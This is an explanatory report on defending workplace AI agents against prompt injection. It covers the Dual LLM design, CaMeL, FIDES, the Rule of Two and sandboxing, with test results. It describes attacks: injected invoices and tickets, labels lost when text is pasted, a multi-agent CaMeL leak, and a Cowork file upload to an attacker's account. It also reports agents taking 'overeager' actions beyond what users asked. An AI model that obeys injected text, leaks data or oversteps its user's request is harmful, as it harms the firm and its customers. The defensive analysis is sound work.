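Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof considers two situations that look identical to an agent, including everything it has been able to check. In one, the request is genuine and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has faked that appearance and it should not. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p.

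If an agent can't tell genuine requests from attacks, it acts on both with the same probability, p. It therefore wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − p and wrongly carries out an attack with probability p. These error rates add up to one, so reducing either raises the other. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 such requests, and ten come from intruders. An agent that acts on 10% of them will on average carry out one attack and refuse 891 genuine requests. If it acts on 90%, it will on average carry out nine attacks and refuse 99 genuine requests.

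Better training can't get around this impossibility result, but the result applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem doesn't establish that one always will, since this depends on what the agent can verify, so the "may" in their title is important. They predict, but don't prove, that such cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

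The clerk's message provides one such pair. A typed request and an unmarked paste of the same sentence are identical to a model that receives only the text. The software around the model can detect when someone pastes, and if it passed that information on, the two inputs would differ.

The proof also applies to a human assistant, who would face the same choice if given the same sentence and no other information. People usually resolve it by getting more information, and an agent can do the same. For example, an agent that could search the clerk's sent mail might discover that the clerk never wrote the approval an email attributes to them.

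The other arguments show only that the problem is difficult. Ye and colleagues measured how existing models perceive roles, and later models could do better. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models can't "reliably distinguish" the importance of instructions by where they came from, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens. This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from current designs, but it doesn't establish a minimum error rate, and Willison accepts that there are ways to make models less likely to obey injected instructions. Chang and colleagues want developers to specify which kinds of injection a defence covers, but they don't claim that defence is impossible.

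There is good evidence that training and clear rules reduce the risk. In the forwarding experiment, adding one sentence cut GPT-5.4's unauthorised emails from 34% to none, and Reflection AI's short policy had a similar effect on injections in tool output. The share of out-of-scope requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out also fell, from 29.9% to 7.0%, when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed it earlier legitimate requests from the same sender. The share fell less for two other models, to about 24%, and the researchers warn that an attacker who took part in those earlier exchanges could gradually widen what the agent treats as permitted.

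OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models, so that the company can fix the weaknesses it finds before wider release. OpenAI reports that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Chang and colleagues give a reason for caution about such results. They examined nine benchmarks and found that most cover only a small part of the range of possible attacks. Even combined, the nine had no tests for 13% of the possible pairings between categories in the researchers' scheme.

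A firm can do better by deciding which requests the assistant should never approve on the basis of text alone. The new address on the supplier's invoice and the changed bank details in OpenAI's example are good candidates. In both cases the assistant can stop and ask the clerk, who doesn't need to judge the wording either and can phone the supplier on the number already in the ledger.

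## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

A firm can enforce some rules in ordinary software around the model, so that they hold even after injected text has misled it. For instance, a mail system could refuse to send payment records to any address that isn't in the supplier ledger. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it could do for its user. On that assumption, the firm has to limit what the agent can do even for its user.

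### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak data if it follows an outsider's instructions, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The building firm's accounts assistant has all three, because it can read the purchase ledger, receive email from outsiders and send email.

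Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the path by which data leaves. But a company that connects several products can recreate the combination even if each vendor has secured its own product. Agentjacking similarly depended on two tools that each looked fairly harmless alone.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft to actions that leak nothing, such as deleting records or paying a bill. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

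Meta uses an email assistant as an example. The assistant's developers could let it read email only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Lists of trusted contacts wouldn't protect the building firm, though, because the intruder is using a regular supplier's mailbox. The invoice would come from a trusted sender, and the intruder could read anything the assistant sent back.

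The rule also requires the company to know when untrusted text is present. In another of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can reach and change production systems, so it has to avoid untrustworthy input. Meta suggests filtering the agent's data sources by author. If an employee pasted in a phisher's prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise, a filter that recorded the employee as the author would let it through. The agent would then have all three properties while appearing to have only two.

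### Keeping outside text away from the planner

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them, and the privileged model receives only a placeholder for anything the quarantined model has read or written.

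If the clerk asks for a summary of the newest invoice, the privileged model plans to fetch it, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The privileged model never reads the invoice or the summary, so the intruder's request reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The plan is fine, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and injected text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead.

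In the researchers' own design, CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then checks those records before each action. Because the notes are untrusted, an address taken from them is too, so the software can ask the user before sending anything there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) states that an injection can alter a value in the plan but can't give instructions to the model that wrote the plan.

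*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar approach from Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and data derived from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

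These lists of readers could help against the intruder in the supplier's mailbox. The supplier is allowed to read its own invoice but not other suppliers' payment details, so the software could block a message containing those details even if it is going to the supplier's usual address.

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the agent reads while carrying it out. FIDES is more flexible, because its planner may choose to read an untrusted text in full. After that, the software treats the planner's decisions as influenced by the text and blocks most consequential actions. The planner can sometimes avoid this restriction by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, because a one-word answer leaves an attacker almost no room to add an instruction.

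### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on.

This security had a cost. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Simulated work | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
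|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Placeholders helped in three of the four environments. In the travel environment, the rules allowed many of the tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost nothing. GPT-4o also often handled the placeholders badly there. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the FIDES result for travel rose to 68%.

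Most of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. A clerk who tells the assistant to "deal with this invoice" is asking for much the same thing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from outside data, because a plan made in advance can't include steps that appear only in the untrusted text.

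CaMeL caused a smaller drop in completed tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

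The perfect scores depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a fair way to test whether the software enforces its rules, but a company doesn't know in advance which types of data attackers will use.

Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers have mostly tested these designs on fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, failed against attackers who adapted to them. Against most of the twelve, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on a model to resist or recognise an attack, whereas CaMeL and FIDES enforce their rules in ordinary software, which is probably harder to fool.

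There is a little evidence for this. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. They used one attack template and a small model, and they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. They also build security tools of this kind themselves. In a different test, *A2M* (2026) reports that attacks on one model still succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time against a defence inspired by FIDES.

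In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the lost usefulness. They told the planner about the labels and rules so that it could avoid breaking them needlessly, and they let it ask the user to endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. In the best case on AgentDojo, their design needed a person's approval about half as often as FIDES did.

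However, endorsing the email makes everything in it trusted. If an intruder had added an eleventh task and the user missed it, the agent could carry out that task without asking.

Companies can already use these labels. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### A ticket that loses its label

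CaMeL, FIDES and the designs based on them all assume that the user's message is trustworthy. Willison warned in 2023 that if attackers can trick users into pasting untrusted content, the defence "isn't going to work at all". Narisetty and colleagues expect systems to fail in practice at the point where software decides who wrote a piece of text.

Suppose a customer's ticket complains that an app keeps logging them out, and also asks for other customers' contact details to be sent to an outside address. The support engineer's assistant can read tickets and customer records and send email, and it uses labels like those in FIDES.

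The engineer first asks the assistant to summarise the ticket, identifying it by number. The software fetches the ticket and labels it untrusted, and the summary gets the same label. The engineer can read the summary. Suppose the planner also reads the ticket and tries to email the customer records. Kolluri and colleagues describe a rule that allows an agent to send data if only trusted text influenced the decision, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. Neither condition is met here, so the software stops the email or asks the engineer.

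If the engineer copies the ticket into the chat and adds "can you deal with this?", the label is normally lost, which disables both checks. The software receives a message from the engineer and labels all of it trusted, so the planner treats the customer's request as part of the engineer's. The outside recipient still has no right to read the records, but only trusted text appears to have influenced the decision, which is enough to satisfy the rule.

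A stricter rule could require both conditions, which would stop this email. It would also stop the engineer from deliberately sending a report to a new client until someone added the client to the list of readers. Under the original rule, the company relies on the model noticing something odd about the ticket, which the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

The same thing can happen between two agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another email a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinator treated the fetched details as untrusted, but it included them in its message to the emailing agent, which trusted the coordinator as its user. An instruction planted in the database then led the emailing agent to send the details to an outsider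 as well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. The flaw was therefore rare in the benchmark, but one demonstration is enough to show that it exists. The engineer who pastes a ticket is in the coordinator's position, but an ordinary chat box has only one field for both the request and the ticket.

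### Trusting all pasted text or none of it

The simplest alternative is to treat everything an employee pastes as untrusted. The table compares the two choices for an assistant that follows rules like those in FIDES.

| What the employee pastes, and why | If pasted text is trusted | If pasted text is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket, to find out what the customer wants | Works, but an injection could trigger other actions | Works, and the assistant only shows an answer |
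| A ticket, to send the customer a reply | Works, with the same risk | Works if the address comes from the company's own records; otherwise needs approval |
| An error log, to have an agent fix the fault | Works, with the same risk | Needs approval, because the fix depends on the log |
| A colleague's ten-step checklist, to have it carried out | Works | Needs ten approvals, or one endorsement |
| A ready-made prompt from a phishing email | The agent may follow it | Needs approval, which the employee may well give |

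Trusting pasted text blocks no work, while distrusting it mainly blocks tasks in which the text determines what the agent should do. Those are often the tasks an employee most wants to hand over. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same dilemma for agents that read a screen, where treating the whole screen as untrusted "destroys utility" and trusting it "compromises safety".

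The FIDES tests give a rough idea of how much label checks would reduce task completion when employees paste in text. A pasted ticket goes straight into the planner's context, as fetched text did for the ordinary agent with label checks. That agent's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks but didn't fall on travel tasks. Replacing the pasted text with a placeholder would probably let the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise fail. The tests used fetched text and an older model, so the effect with pasted text today could be quite different.

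As a middle option, a company's chat software could trust what employees type and distrust what they paste, except for text from their own documents. If the company controls both the ticket system and the chat, it could keep the label attached to text copied from a ticket. This would catch the ordinary case, in which an engineer copies a ticket without thinking about it, but would miss a ticket that the engineer retyped or summarised from memory.

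Labels can also be lost inside the system, because models paraphrase and combine what they read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

Uploaded files are easier to handle because a file can carry a record of its origin. In the design in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, a file downloaded from the internet stays marked as untrusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest labeling everything users upload so that its contents could not be used in irreversible actions, such as sending external email, unless someone granted an exception.

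Tallam and Miller also criticise CaMeL for assuming that the first message is harmless, since a phisher may have supplied it. They would screen that message for suspicious links and phrases, but screening might miss a prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise, which mostly read like routine work. Their other proposal, stricter checks for riskier actions, is more promising because it can apply to a dangerous step no matter who wrote the request. The agent could read freely, but it would need a quick confirmation to use untrusted data in changes to the user's own files, and stronger approval to send email or pay money.

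### Approval requests and sandboxes

Most of these designs ask the user to approve doubtful actions, so they rely on the user reading the request. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, which fits that prediction, and Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks of launch.

Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ask for permission less often. It ran the agent in a sandbox, where it could read files and change those in its working folder but had no network access by default. Because these limits ruled out many dangerous actions, the agent could do more without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

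A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and get back onto the network.

Anthropic also built an automatic alternative to human approval in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier controls which commands may run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. Willison reports that auto mode has since become the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

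These figures don't show whether the classifier is better than a person, because Anthropic's article on containment gives no rate at which people approve harmful requests. A fair comparison would test both on the same risky actions. The 17% is also weak evidence about pasted prompts, because an action may not look overeager when the user's own message contains the request.

Anthropic chose stricter isolation for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it didn't expect office workers to judge technical commands. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which can access only the folders the user has selected. The user's stored passwords and keys stay outside it. But the employer's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to check logs afterwards.

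An outside researcher reported an attack that still got data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Cowork's egress control, which limits where the agent can send data, allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which was on the approved list because Cowork can't work without it.

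Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request to that address that didn't carry the session's own credentials. It now regards approving an address as granting access to every function available there. This matters for any company that lets an agent contact a file-sharing or chat service, because an outsider can open an account on the same service. The egress control has to check both the site and whose account receives the data.

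Egress controls and file restrictions are less useful for the accounts assistant than for a coding agent, because the accounts assistant has to read the ledger and email suppliers to do its job. The firm would need to narrow its access to both, such as by letting it read only one supplier's records at a time.

### What official bodies advise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also favours limiting the damage. David C cautions about using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. For the building firm, that could mean letting the assistant check invoices but leaving payments to people and ordinary accounting software.

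The centre has also joined America's CISA and other agencies in issuing guidance on adopting AI agents, an effort led by Australia's cyber security agency. NIST has a separate project on how agents should identify themselves and what they should be allowed to do. Anthropic recommends both the guidance and the NIST project for matters beyond containment, such as governance and monitoring.

Many internal tools act with the employee's full access, so it matters whose identity an agent uses. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suspects the answer may be a mixture. Cowork's virtual machine gets a limited credential for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own. This is close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare. The limited credential restricts what an injection can reach even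 when the software wrongly trusts the injected text.

### Harm that stays within the rules

An agent can mislead an employee without breaking any rule about tools or data. In FIDES, an injected email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the software will deliver it. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring message contents to be trusted too, but the assistant could then no longer send summaries of outside email. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes misleading text from its aims, and Meta does the same for misinformation in an agent's answers. The phishing emails that Barracuda found, which were written to make an assistant vouch for them, would therefore get past all three designs.

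Software can have trouble telling genuine payments from fraudulent ones. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains the correct account but also an instruction to pay a "service fee" into another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so checking the tool or the source of the details cannot distinguish them.

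One design compares each action with a plan drawn from the user's request, and passes unclear cases to a model that can approve the action, block it or ask the user. On AgentDojo, it completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks and let 0.34% of attacks through. On a benchmark whose attacks resemble legitimate evidence, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time. Letting a model judge the unclear cases makes the design flexible, but it also means the design can't offer a guarantee for them.

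Even when the software works as designed, the money is lost if the clerk approves the fraudulent payment. Labels could make the approval request more useful by recording that the account number came from this morning's email. The software could then compare that number with the one in the ledger and show the clerk both. This would give the clerk a specific reason to phone the supplier, which a generic "Allow this payment?" prompt does not.
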